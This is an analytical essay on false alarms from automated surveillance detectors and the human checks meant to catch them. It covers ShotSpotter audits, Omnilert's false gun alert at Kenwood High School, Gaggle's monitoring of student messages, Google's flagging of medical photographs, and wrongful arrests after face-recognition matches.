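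However, the reviewer has only the recording that the software judged, so the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes, as the X-ray inspectors and their detection model did.

### What officers found in Chicago and New York

Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021), in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, examined 50,176 alerts that ShotSpotter had classified as probable gunfire between January 2020 and May 2021, or about 97 a day. The police recorded evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of them (9.1%). They recorded no outcome for another 8,346, but even if all of those had produced evidence, the share would have been 26%.

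New York's figures are similar. The New York City Comptroller (2024), in *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight of Its Agreement with ShotSpotter Inc.*, gives the results of 940 alerts that officers responded to in June 2023:

| What officers concluded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

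In the months auditors sampled in 2022 and 2023, officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts, depending on the month. They spent about 427 hours that June on alerts they couldn't confirm.

SoundThinking claims that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate, with a false-positive rate below 0.5%. Edgeworth Analytics, a consulting firm that the company hired, checked this claim using the mistakes that police departments had reported to the company, so an alert counted as correct if nobody reported a problem with it. Officers who find an empty street have little reason to report a mistake, and usually can't tell whether there was one.

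The company replies to the audits that finding no evidence of a shooting doesn't prove the alarm was false. This is a good objection, because revolvers don't eject their casings, a person who fires from a car may drive away with the casings, and officers searching in the dark can overlook them. Witnesses may also not want to talk to the police.

But the objection doesn't support the figure of 97% either. New York's PPV in June 2023 was 13% if all 771 unconfirmed alerts were false and 95% if all of them were real shots, and it could have been almost anywhere in between. The audits give a minimum, while the company's method gives something close to a maximum because it counts doubtful alerts as true, as the Metropolitan Police do with their unconfirmed face matches.

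Supporters also argue that the microphones detect shootings that nobody reports. Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac (2016), in *The geography, incidence, and underreporting of gun violence*, found that only about 12% of the gunfire that ShotSpotter recorded in Washington, D.C., led to an emergency call about shots. Some people surely don't call because they are used to gunfire or distrust the police. But the calculation assumes that everything ShotSpotter recorded as gunfire was gunfire. If some of it was fireworks, residents who recognized the sound wouldn't have called the police.

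A city could settle much of this by firing blanks and setting off firecrackers at known times and places, without telling the reviewers. The test would also show how many harmless bangs the reviewers reject, which the audits can't show because they cover only alerts the reviewers approved.

An alert can affect people nearby even if officers find nothing. The Chicago police documented at least one investigatory stop for 1,056 of the alerts, or 2.1%. The Inspector General also found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. A false alert can therefore contribute to the stop or search of a person who wasn't there when it happened, and a neighborhood with many microphones and fireworks will gradually look more dangerous in police records than it is.

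The responses also take officers away from other work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares estimate that the introduction of ShotSpotter across Chicago's police districts delayed the dispatch of officers to emergency calls by about a minute and their arrival by nearly two. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024.

### Who checks a picture of a gun?

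Gun-detection cameras are easier to evaluate than microphones because someone can usually find the object and see what it was. Reviewers also have better evidence. ZeroEyes relies on its own analysts to review alarms, while Baltimore County had two sets of reviewers in October 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, Omnilert's monitoring team checked images first and sent any that seemed to show a gun to the school district's safety staff, with a short video and the camera's location.

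Review by company analysts doesn't stop every false alarm. The Washington Post reported in December 2025 that police had rushed to a Florida middle school after ZeroEyes passed on an alarm about a student in a military costume who was carrying a clarinet. The company defended the decision, and its analysts may have been right to risk sending police unnecessarily rather than miss a rifle. Still, a person had verified this alarm, although the company claims that human review eliminates all false positives.

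Vendors publish claims about how well their software works more readily than complete counts of their alarms. Omnilert says its software distinguishes guns from cell phones, hand tools and common office objects, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. Baltimore County Public Schools says county police and school officials showed a county councilman examples of alerts that had helped prevent "bad outcomes", but its statement doesn't give the number of such alerts.

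The best independent figure comes from the Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state body that investigates schools. It examined Baltimore County's Omnilert system after the incident at Kenwood High School and found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts sent to staff since 2023 had required a call to the police, according to the Baltimore Banner.

The New Republic goes further, writing that the office found 99% of the alerts to be false positives, and WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* attributes a similar figure to the office. But an alert that doesn't require the police can still be correct, for example if the camera detected an officer's pistol. The share of alerts that showed real guns could therefore be higher than 1%. It could also be lower, if some of the alerts sent to the police showed something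 harmless.

Lon Engel, the lawyer for the students in the Kenwood case, told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that the county has 12 false positives a day, which is about 4,400 a year, or roughly one for each camera every two years. He is not a neutral source, but his figure is consistent with the Inspector General's "thousands". If the figure is right, the district's reviewers have prevented thousands of needless police visits to schools, which is a strong argument for having them.

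The same figures reflect less well on the first reviewers, Omnilert's team. If they screened all these alerts before forwarding them, they passed on more than 99 that did not need the police for every one that did. The company presumably tells its team to forward anything doubtful, since the school's staff will look again. In a statement to WMAR-2 News, it called missing a real gun "the worst possible outcome". But a district that bought the company's monitoring and had no reviewers of its own might assume that the police should act on every alert it received.

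None of these numbers measures how many guns the cameras miss. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that Omnilert's software didn't detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025. No software can recognize a gun that the camera can't see, so this case is weak evidence about the software's accuracy. But it shows that a school may be unsafe even when the system raises no alarm.

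Maryland has begun a two-year study of weapon detection in its public middle and high schools. The first year was for documenting which systems the schools use, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). The published reports will leave out information about individual schools and school systems because state law protects it. Parents may therefore not learn how well their own district's cameras work, even if the study measures error rates.

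### The Kenwood alarm, minute by minute

On Monday, October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, waiting for a ride home. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The following times come from Baltimore County Public Schools, except for the time of dispatch, which comes from the students' legal complaint:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
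| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a member of the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Officers are on their way, according to the complaint |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

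Allen told WMAR-2 News that about eight police cars pulled up and that officers got out with their guns pointed at him. They ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him. According to The Baltimore Banner, he said they then bent him over the hood of a car and searched him. They found only the empty bag he had put in his pocket.

Accounts differ on what looked like a gun. An Omnilert spokesman blamed the lighting, the bag's coloring and the way Allen was holding it, and said most people would still see a gun in the picture. The Inspector General's report attributes the alarm to the position and angle of the student's hand. He was holding an unidentified item at about hip level, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. The police showed Allen the image, and he told The Baltimore Banner that it "looked like a bag of chips". Omnilert has not released the picture, citing its privacy policy.

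The district's reviewers evidently agreed with Allen, although Omnilert's monitoring team had taken the object for a gun. The reviewers may have been better at the task or less hurried, but they also had a video of what happened around the flagged moment, while the company's team, by its own account, had judged an image. The next frame of a video can show that a hand that seemed to be gripping a pistol is reaching into a bag of chips.

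CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that the alarm was cancelled after the police had searched the students. This seems to be wrong, because the district's timeline and the students' own complaint both put the cancellation well before the police set out. The review took two minutes and was correct. The police could then have learned that there was nothing to respond to during the 11 minutes before the principal called them, or the four minutes between that call and dispatch.

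### Why the cancellation did not stop the response

The district's safety staff decide whether to call the police, so principals and other staff receive the notices only "for awareness purposes". The principal, Kate Smith, had no formal role in that decision.

The district seemed unsure of the protocol at first. Its spokeswoman told The Baltimore Banner that Smith had followed protocol by informing the school's police officer. Later that week, she clarified that administrators are expected to deal directly with the central security staff. If the spokeswoman could get this wrong, so could a principal who thinks a student has a gun. It would also be hard to forbid principals from contacting police, because any member of the public may report a gun, and a principal who waited for permission during a real shooting would be blamed for the delay.

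Sending the notification to 15 people made a call like this more likely. Ten worked for the county police and five for the school system, and any of them could set off a response by phone, bypassing the two reviewers who checked alarms one after the other. The officers with handheld devices in Romford had much the same power, since they could stop a person whom the control room had already rejected as a match.

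With enough alarms, even careful recipients will occasionally miss a cancellation and call the police. Suppose that 15 people receive each of 12 false alarms a day, and that each person has a 1 in 50,000 chance of making this mistake each time. That gives 65,700 chances a year and about 1.3 needless armed responses. With three recipients, there would be one about every four years. The 1 in 50,000 figure is invented, but the expected number of mistaken calls falls in proportion to the number of people who get the alarm. However, people who no longer receive it can't lock a door or move students away from a real gunman until somebody else alerts them.

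The district says Smith did not know about the cancellation when she called. According to the Baltimore Banner's account of the Inspector General's report, she opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The cancellation came in a separate text, and the investigators found that somebody zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could overlook it. Smith then tried to contact the safety staff and spoke to the police. She noticed the cancellation only after the police had told her that officers had cleared the school grounds.

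The principal's attempt to check the alarm by examining the picture closely may have helped to hide the message cancelling it. An alert and its cancellation should appear in the same place, so that anyone who opens the picture also sees that the reviewers have dismissed it. The Inspector General similarly recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees the alert in the same format.

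Smith might have learned to look for a cancellation in training, but it is doubtful that she had any. District staff told the investigators that administrators and principals had received in-person training before the system went live. The investigators couldn't verify this because nobody gave them attendance records. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had provided no individual training. *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, UA.News' summary of Ars Technica's reporting, says that, according to the report, Smith had not been trained on Omnilert.

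UA.News also reports that Smith told the school's officer in a message that the object "might not" be a weapon. Her doubt was lost somewhere between that message, the call to the precinct and the dispatch, and the first patrol car arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Losing that doubt also made the report sound like a new sighting by someone at the school, although it came from the same picture that the reviewers had dismissed.

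The alert arrived outside school hours, so the school's officer passed it to the precinct. According to WMAR-2 News, the Inspector General's report warns that the school system loses control over an alert once the police are involved. The district could cancel a notice in Omnilert's system, but this didn't cancel the precinct's call, and the patrol cars would have been stopped only if someone had connected the cancellation to the call. The three people who had canceled the alert, including a police sergeant, had no reason to think anyone was still acting on it.

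The district says it retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and will adopt the report's recommendations, which include training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts. These measures address the causes the investigators identified, but it will be difficult to tell whether they work, because failures like the one at Kenwood are so rare that a year without another would be little evidence that they do.

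### Was the alarm biased?

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes racial bias played a part. The Inspector General found no evidence of bias. The Baltimore Banner reports that this was because Omnilert's software doesn't use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object.

This reasoning doesn't fully support the conclusion. Software can make more mistakes about one group without receiving information about race, for instance if an object is harder to distinguish from a dark-skinned hand in poor light. To test for this, investigators would have to compare how often the cameras wrongly flag students of different groups who are holding similar objects. The coverage of the report doesn't mention such a test. If Engel is right that there are about 4,400 false alerts a year, there would be enough to run one, but the district would first have to record whom each alert showed.

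Davis also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. That can't be answered by analyzing the software, because the call was a human decision, and one call isn't enough to establish a pattern either way.

### What the students allege

Allen and the three friends who were with him sued in Baltimore County Circuit Court on November 17, 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal, the district's head of school safety and several police officers. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* gives the most detailed account of the complaint. The claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest and negligence. No court has ruled on them.

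The complaint alleges that at least six police cars came and that officers handcuffed and searched all four students. Earlier reports had focused on Allen. One officer reportedly told them that "AI is not the best". Another allegedly thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". The complaint also quotes messages in which the principal and the school's officer joked about the chips afterward. The district and the police declined to comment to WMAR-2 News.

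Omnilert had given the alert a 90% confidence rating, according to the complaint. Like the drill's score of 0.86, this rating probably wasn't the chance that the student had a gun, since fewer than 1% of the district's alerts required the police.

The complaint differs from the Inspector General's report on whether the principal knew about the cancellation. As WMAR-2 News describes the lawsuit, she "overrode" the cancellation, which suggests that she knew about it. The report concludes that she hadn't noticed it. The account in International Business Times UK says only that she didn't acknowledge the notice. A clearer display might have prevented the police response if she missed the message. But if she saw it and called anyway, the district has to make clear who can overrule its reviewers and on what grounds.

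Omnilert says that its system sent the picture to people for review, that the district's staff canceled the alert within about two minutes, and that everyone who had received it was notified. The company says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", and it told WMAR-2 News that it was truly sorry for the students' fear. Its account is largely accurate about the district's review, but it omits that Omnilert's own team had already approved the picture and that the alert went to the police and the principal before the district's staff had decided anything. Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* (2025) notes that Omnilert advertises a three-step process in which a person verifies the detection before the notifications go out. A person did verify this detection first, but that person worked for Omnilert. The district's staff, whose decision was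 supposed to count, got the alert at the same time as everyone else. According to the complaint, the district had configured the system this way.

The students want damages and a court order that would stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. A pause would prevent false alarms from the cameras but also remove whatever protection they provide, and nobody has published evidence of how much that is.

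The lawsuit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture of Allen and didn't look at it before drawing their guns. If so, they skipped the last check. Looking at it might not have helped much, since Omnilert's reviewers had looked at an image of the same scene under calmer conditions and seen a gun. The officers needed to know that three people had already watched the video and canceled the alert. Ten members of their department had received that message.

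## How are alarms from students' messages and private photographs checked?

A reviewer can read exactly what a student typed and doesn't have to act before someone disappears into a crowd. But the words alone may not show whether the student was serious. In IndyStar's *Schools can monitor students to the keystroke. Is it worth it?*, Orion Barbosa recalls telling a friend, on her school laptop, that she was going to "punt" a teacher "into the sun". By the end of the day she was in the principal's office, where printouts of her messages were waiting. The administrators knew what she had written but thought the joke might be a threat.

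### How a message reaches the school

Gaggle, an American company, monitors about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 school districts. Bryan and Lurye (2025) describe the process in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press. Software scans what students write and search for on school laptops at any hour, and on their own devices while they are logged into a school account. If it finds signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence, it sends a screenshot to a Gaggle employee, who alerts the school if they think the problem may be serious. When the danger seems imminent, the company phones school officials. In the rare cases where nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student.

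The company's reviewer judges text written by a student they don't know. School staff see the same screenshot but can also consider what they know about the student.

O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that sell online monitoring of students and found that six reported having a human review team. They did not count Gaggle among the six, but Gaggle says it employs trained reviewers, so seven is probably closer. Where a company has no reviewers, the first person to read an alert may be a principal or counselor. Only Gaggle and Netsweeper reported contacting the police themselves.

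### What the alerts in Lawrence were about

Companies rarely publish their rate of false alerts, but the Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework.

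If Gaggle's reviewers saw these alerts first, as the company's procedure implies, the PPV of just over one third describes alerts that had already passed a human check. The records don't show how many other alerts the reviewers had dismissed. The officials' verdicts can also be wrong, since a student who wrote about suicide may tell a counselor that it was a joke.

Homework predictably causes false alarms because an essay about a problem uses the same words as a student who has it. One Lawrence graduate said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". In Vancouver, Washington, the false alarms included an essay on the importance of consent and a short story with a mildly violent scene. The teacher who set the assignment could have dismissed such an alert immediately, but a reviewer at the company usually cannot know there was an assignment.

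In a Lawrence photography class, Gaggle flagged students' pictures as possible nudity, and the principal's office called the students in. The system had already automatically deleted the pictures from their Google Drives. Students who had copies on their own devices could show that the alarm was false. Deleting a file before anyone at the school reviews it can destroy the evidence that would clear the student. The district later adjusted the software's settings to reduce false alerts.

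Students in Lawrence sued the district in 2025 over what they consider unconstitutional surveillance. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it no longer used Gaggle. The district didn't mention that it had switched to a competitor, ManagedMethods. O'Daffer and colleagues found no mention of a human review team on that company's website, so the district's own staff may now have to check all the alarms.

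The number of alerts varies widely between districts. In Vancouver, Gaggle issued alerts about roughly 10% of students within a year. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety program received nearly 500 alerts in four years, or about one a year for every 800 students. Students in Vancouver are unlikely to be in trouble 80 times as often, so the districts probably use different settings, or Polk County's count may include only the alerts that reached its safety program.

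### The joke that led to an arrest

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at a Tennessee middle school was chatting with classmates through her school account, which Gaggle monitored. Her friends had teased her about her tan that day and called her "Mexican", which she isn't. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's", and she was arrested before the end of the morning.

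Her parents allege in a lawsuit that she was interrogated and strip-searched, and that they couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

The girl's mother calls the comment wrong and stupid, but blames technology that picks up words without looking at context. Anyone could have learned the context by asking the girl or her friends. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which gives officials a strong reason not to spend time finding out whether a message was a joke. The law may therefore remove the main advantage of reviewing text, which is that the message remains available while someone checks it.

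Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the product as intended and should have treated the message as "a teachable moment". He has a point, because the arrest was a human decision. Still, a company that sells alerts in states with such laws can expect some alerts to go straight to the police.

In another case that Lurye reports, Snapchat's software detected a girl's joke about school shootings in a private post, and the company alerted the FBI. There was no school official to ask about the post, and the girl was arrested at school within hours.

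Waiting isn't always safe. If a student writes late at night about taking an overdose, a reviewer who spends an hour looking for context may be too late. Even an unsure reviewer can reasonably phone a parent about that message, because a mistaken call usually does little harm. The girl in Tennessee, by contrast, was at school when staff could have spoken to her, and the day she had named was Thursday.

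### Do the alerts prevent suicides and violence?

A Gaggle spokeswoman told Education Week (2021) that the company had saved 1,408 lives in one year. Gaggle based the count on school districts' reports, flagged material containing a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. Counting every such plan as a life saved assumes that, without Gaggle, no friend, parent or teacher would have stepped in and the student would have died. Many of these students may have needed help urgently, but the figure is not a credible estimate of deaths prevented.

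The individual cases are more persuasive. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In a district near Seattle, a student who may have been a trafficking victim used the monitoring to ask for help, knowing that staff would read the messages. A counselor in Vancouver said the software is good at catching suicide risk and self-harm, but that students find ways around it once they know about it. If so, its hit rate may fall as students learn what it flags.

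Independent researchers can't yet say how often the alerts help. A 2023 report by RAND, an American research institute, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, but according to K-12 Dive, RAND still considered the software potentially useful for preventing suicide. RAND researchers later explained in TIME that no study had followed up flagged students to see whether they had really been at risk, or checked how many at-risk students the software had missed. In 2025, O'Daffer and colleagues still found little research on whether the products work. A single district has too few suicides for a useful before-and-after comparison, but researchers could compare hundreds of districts that adopted the software at different times.

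Without such a study, much depends on how the school responds to an alert. If one third of alerts are correct, talking to every flagged student is justified when missing a real problem is more than twice as harmful as an unnecessary conversation. That condition seems easy to meet, at least if the conversation is kind. One counselor in Vancouver welcomed false alarms as a chance to get to know students.

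Whether a PPV is high enough depends on how people respond to the alerts. In Polk County, the alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalization cases under a state law on mental health evaluations, about one for every seven alerts. We can't tell from this figure how many of the 72 students were in danger. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember these evaluations as traumatic.

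Even a correct alert can harm a student if the school doesn't know enough about the student's family. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had revealed a student's LGBTQ+ identity to unsupportive relatives. The board voted to stop using the software in 2023.

A district that reviews alerts also needs people who can help students afterwards. Vancouver's contract costs $328,036 for three years, about as much as one more counselor. Which is the better purchase depends largely on whether the district's counselors lack information about students in trouble or time to see the ones they already know about.

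### Known pictures and new ones

Technology companies use two methods to find images of child sexual abuse in users' files. The first compares files with known images. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, converts each image in a database of known abuse pictures into a digital code. It can recognize a copy even after someone has altered it slightly.

The second method classifies pictures that nobody has seen before. Google introduced software for this in 2018 and shared it with other companies, including Facebook. Unlike matching, it can lead investigators to children whose abuse nobody has reported.

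The two methods can go wrong in different ways. A match with a known image, like a license plate alert, depends on whether two items are the same and whether the database entry is right. Software that classifies a new picture has to infer what the picture shows from its appearance, as a gun-detection camera does. A family's own photograph of a sick child won't be in a database of known abuse, but it may look similar enough to abuse images to set off the classification software.

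### Photographs for the doctor

In February 2021, Google flagged photographs that two fathers had taken of their children for medical reasons. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes one of them, Mark, from San Francisco, who photographed a painful swelling in his toddler's groin. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment. Mark's phone automatically backed up the photographs to Google, whose software flagged them, and a Google reviewer approved the alarm.

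Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account, and he lost his emails, contacts and pictures, and later his phone number. Google reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organization that collects such reports. The police obtained warrants for everything in the account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator, who had tried to reach Mark but found that his phone number and email address no longer worked, concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark learned about the investigation from a letter in December.

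In Houston, Google flagged another father's photographs of his son's infection. A detective quickly cleared him after seeing his messages to the pediatrician.

Automation bias may have influenced Google's reviewers, but they could have made this mistake without misreading anything. The reporter had seen Mark's photographs and considered the decision to flag them understandable. The reason for taking the photographs distinguished them from abuse, and the evidence of that reason was in the family's correspondence with the doctor.

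Google says it has consulted pediatricians so that its reviewers can recognize medical conditions, and that the reviewers saw no rash or redness in Mark's pictures. This training should prevent some errors, but a reviewer who looks for symptoms still has to judge a photograph's purpose from the image alone, and a worried parent may photograph a symptom that barely shows.

Google rejected Mark's appeal within days, without giving a reason, even though he had supplied the missing context by describing the infection. He later sent the police report, but that failed too. Google told the newspaper that a search of his account had also found a problematic video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't open the video to check, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. Google stood by its decisions in both cases even though the police had cleared the men.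 It changed its appeals process for such cases at the end of 2022, according to the headline of *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (Tsai, 2023).

Looking for context can be intrusive too. The EFF says Google employees went through Mark's whole collection of family photographs, and the police warrants covered even more of his private life. A second check of a suspicious suitcase exposes only its contents, but investigators who want to know why someone took a photograph may have to read years of messages, unless they ask the person, as the Houston detective did.

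A false alarm can also be counted as a success in the statistics. NCMEC reported alerting authorities to more than 4,260 "potential new child victims" in 2021, and The New York Times found that the two fathers' sons were among them.

### How many reports concern a crime?

German police publish figures on what happens to NCMEC's reports. Staff at the BKA, the federal criminal police, first decide whether a report is relevant to a crime, then work out which local force is responsible and send it the report. The totals in the following table come from a BKA chart and a press release (BKA, 2025), and the numbers of relevant reports come from a government answer published by the German parliament (Bundestag, 2025).

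| Year | Reports from NCMEC | Relevant under German criminal law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180,287 | 89,336 | 50% |
| 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 | 52% |

The BKA's *Keine Entwarnung* gives more than 100,000 relevant reports for 2025. Security.NL's *Duitse politie* says most reports that year were irrelevant and quotes Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who opposes the scanning, as putting the number of irrelevant reports at 113,000. If these claims are right, between 47% and 50% of the reports were relevant.

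Breyer calls the irrelevant reports false alarms, and *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, similarly describes half of the reports as false. But some of the irrelevant reports didn't come from a detector, because NCMEC also passes on reports from the public. In other cases, the software may have identified the content correctly. The BKA applies German law, while an American company applies American law and its own rules, so a picture can be reportable in one country and legal in the other. A medical photograph like Mark's would also count as irrelevant, even if the software had correctly recognized what was in it.

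The figures therefore can't be used to calculate the software's PPV. They don't separate known images from new ones, or show how many alarms the companies' own reviewers dismissed. Breyer's complaint about privacy still applies whatever caused the error, because someone whose lawful family photograph reaches the police has lost privacy even if the software described the photograph accurately.

Even when a report is relevant and the alarm correctly flagged a picture, the person behind it isn't always a dangerous adult. According to Security.NL, 40% of the investigations concern children aged 10 to 14. Breyer says these children take pictures of themselves or share images without thinking.

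A checker can catch some mistakes without any further context, just by looking at the material. In June 2026, Meister reported in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (2026) that the BKA had accused a hosting company of distributing child abuse material. The material was two legal YouTube videos, one of them apparently a documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. The police had evidently not looked at the videos, although a few minutes of viewing would have been enough to spot the error, and they admitted it only after Meister asked about it.

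## How do false-positive rates turn into harm to innocent people?

A false alarm that a reviewer dismisses within seconds does almost no harm, but the same alarm can put an innocent person in jail for months if everyone who handles it believes it. To estimate harm from a false-positive rate, we therefore also need to know how many people the system scans and what happens after an alarm.

### Five factors that multiply

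The expected harm to innocent people is a product:

expected harm = N × f × u × a × W

Here N is the number of harmless people scanned, f is the false-positive rate, u is the share of false alarms that the reviewer approves, a is the chance that somebody then acts on an approved alarm, and W is the average harm of a mistaken response.

In the example of a million passers-by, the face system raises about 1,000 false alarms, and the operator approves 10% of them, or about 100. In the early London trials, officers stopped 22 of the 26 people whose matches they had approved, or 85%. At that rate, the million scans would lead to about 85 mistaken stops.

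Halving any of the factors halves the harm, so a police force can reduce harm without better software, for example by sending one officer to ask a question instead of four with drawn guns. A bad rule can increase the harm. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) cites a statement by Bennie Thompson, a senior member of Congress, about the face recognition app used by ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Thompson said ICE officials had told Congress that a match is "definitive" and that officers may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. If officers follow that rule, u is 1 and the human check removes no false matches.

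A better detector can also lead to more harm if its owner uses it more widely. Suppose a force gets software with a tenth of the old false-positive rate and scans 20 times as many people:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 1 million | 20 million |
| False-positive rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| Mistaken stops | 85 | 170 |
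| Risk of a mistaken stop per scan | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 120,000 |

Each scan is now a tenth as likely to stop an innocent person, but twice as many innocent people are stopped because the force scans far more people. If it had kept to the original million, the new software would have reduced the mistaken stops to eight or nine. The expansion may still be worthwhile. If wanted people are as common among the extra passers-by, the new system raises 900 true alarms instead of 45. But police presumably put their first cameras where they expected to find the most wanted people, so later cameras will probably find fewer.

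### From a glance to a lasting record

The severity of a mistaken response varies far more than the other factors usually do. Police arrested two of the people in this table, Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps, after face searches, and deputies searched Alek Schott's truck because of where he had driven.

| What happens to the innocent person | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer glances at a picture and dismisses the alarm | Most false face alarms in the example of a million passers-by | Seconds |
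| Officers ask questions | Six people after false alerts in London | Usually minutes |
| Officers search a vehicle | Schott, Texas, 2022 | 76 minutes |
| Officers point guns | A couple in Arkansas, 2026 | Several minutes |
| Police make an arrest | Dillon, Florida, 2024 | A night in jail, then months of prosecution |
| A court or jail detains the person | Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | Six months |
| A record remains | Dillon's mugshot, still online | Possibly for life |

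Suppose the 85 mistaken stops were 80 five-minute conversations, four searches as long as Schott's and one detention as long as Lipps's. The conversations and searches would take about 700 minutes, and the detention about 260,000. Even if only one mistaken stop in 10,000 led to a detention that long, these detentions would account for about three quarters of all the time lost. A police force that judges its system by the typical mistaken stop will therefore miss most of the harm.

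The length of a stop at gunpoint is a poor measure of its harm, because even a short one could end in a death. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) describes how officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, held a couple at gunpoint after a Flock camera misread their license plate. Their six-week-old baby was alone in the back of the car.

Ordinary stops may also affect people's mental health. For *Aggressive Policing and the Mental Health of Young Urban Men* (2014), Amanda Geller, Jeffrey Fagan and two colleagues surveyed 1,261 men aged 18 to 26 in New York City. Men who reported more stops, or more intrusive ones, also reported more symptoms of anxiety and trauma. The survey can't establish that the stops caused the symptoms, because anxious men may remember more stops or attract more attention from the police.

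A 2019 study by Juan Del Toro and colleagues provides somewhat stronger evidence because it surveyed the same teenage boys, most of them black or Latino, several times. Boys whom the police had stopped reported more delinquent behavior up to 18 months later, after the researchers accounted for their earlier behavior. Psychological distress seemed to explain part of the link. Some other difference between the boys could account for the link, but if the stops caused it, a mistaken stop can contribute to the behavior it was meant to prevent. Neither study looked specifically at stops that followed false alarms.

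### Arrests after searches of stored photographs

Unlike live facial recognition, a search of stored photographs starts with a picture of an unknown suspect. The police compare it with a database of mugshots, driver's license photographs or pictures from the internet. The search covers everybody in the database, including people who were a thousand miles from the crime.

St. Louis has more than 250,000 mugshots in its system. If the software wrongly matched one face in 100,000, a single search would produce two or three innocent lookalikes. In a database of 25 million, it would produce about 250. The real suspect may not be in the database, in which case every candidate is innocent.

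The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 15 people in the United States were known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false match. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler had earlier named 14, arrested between 2019 and 2025. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024. He isn't among the 14, so the total is at least 16 unless he is the fifteenth.

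The true number of cases is probably higher than 15, because police rarely disclose that they used facial recognition. The 15 cases show how the human check failed, but they can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many searches police make.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined the eight wrongful arrests known at the time and found that police had made all of them without independent evidence connecting the person to the crime. Of the 23 police departments with sufficiently detailed records, 15 had made at least one such arrest, in most cases against their own policies. Some of those suspects may have been guilty, but the police had not investigated enough to find out.

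The software correctly recognized one of the eight, Jason Vernau, in a bank's video, but the bank had sent the police the wrong clip. He had cashed a legitimate check on the day of the fraud, which the police could have learned from the time of the transaction. Yu and Wessler leave him out, presumably because the match was correct.

Yu and Wessler mention specific checks that police skipped, or contradictions that police overlooked, in eight of their 14 cases. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect. Police arrested Nijeer Parks before getting the results of DNA and fingerprint tests, which pointed to somebody else. The other four people lived far from the crimes, and police apparently never checked whether they had been in the area.

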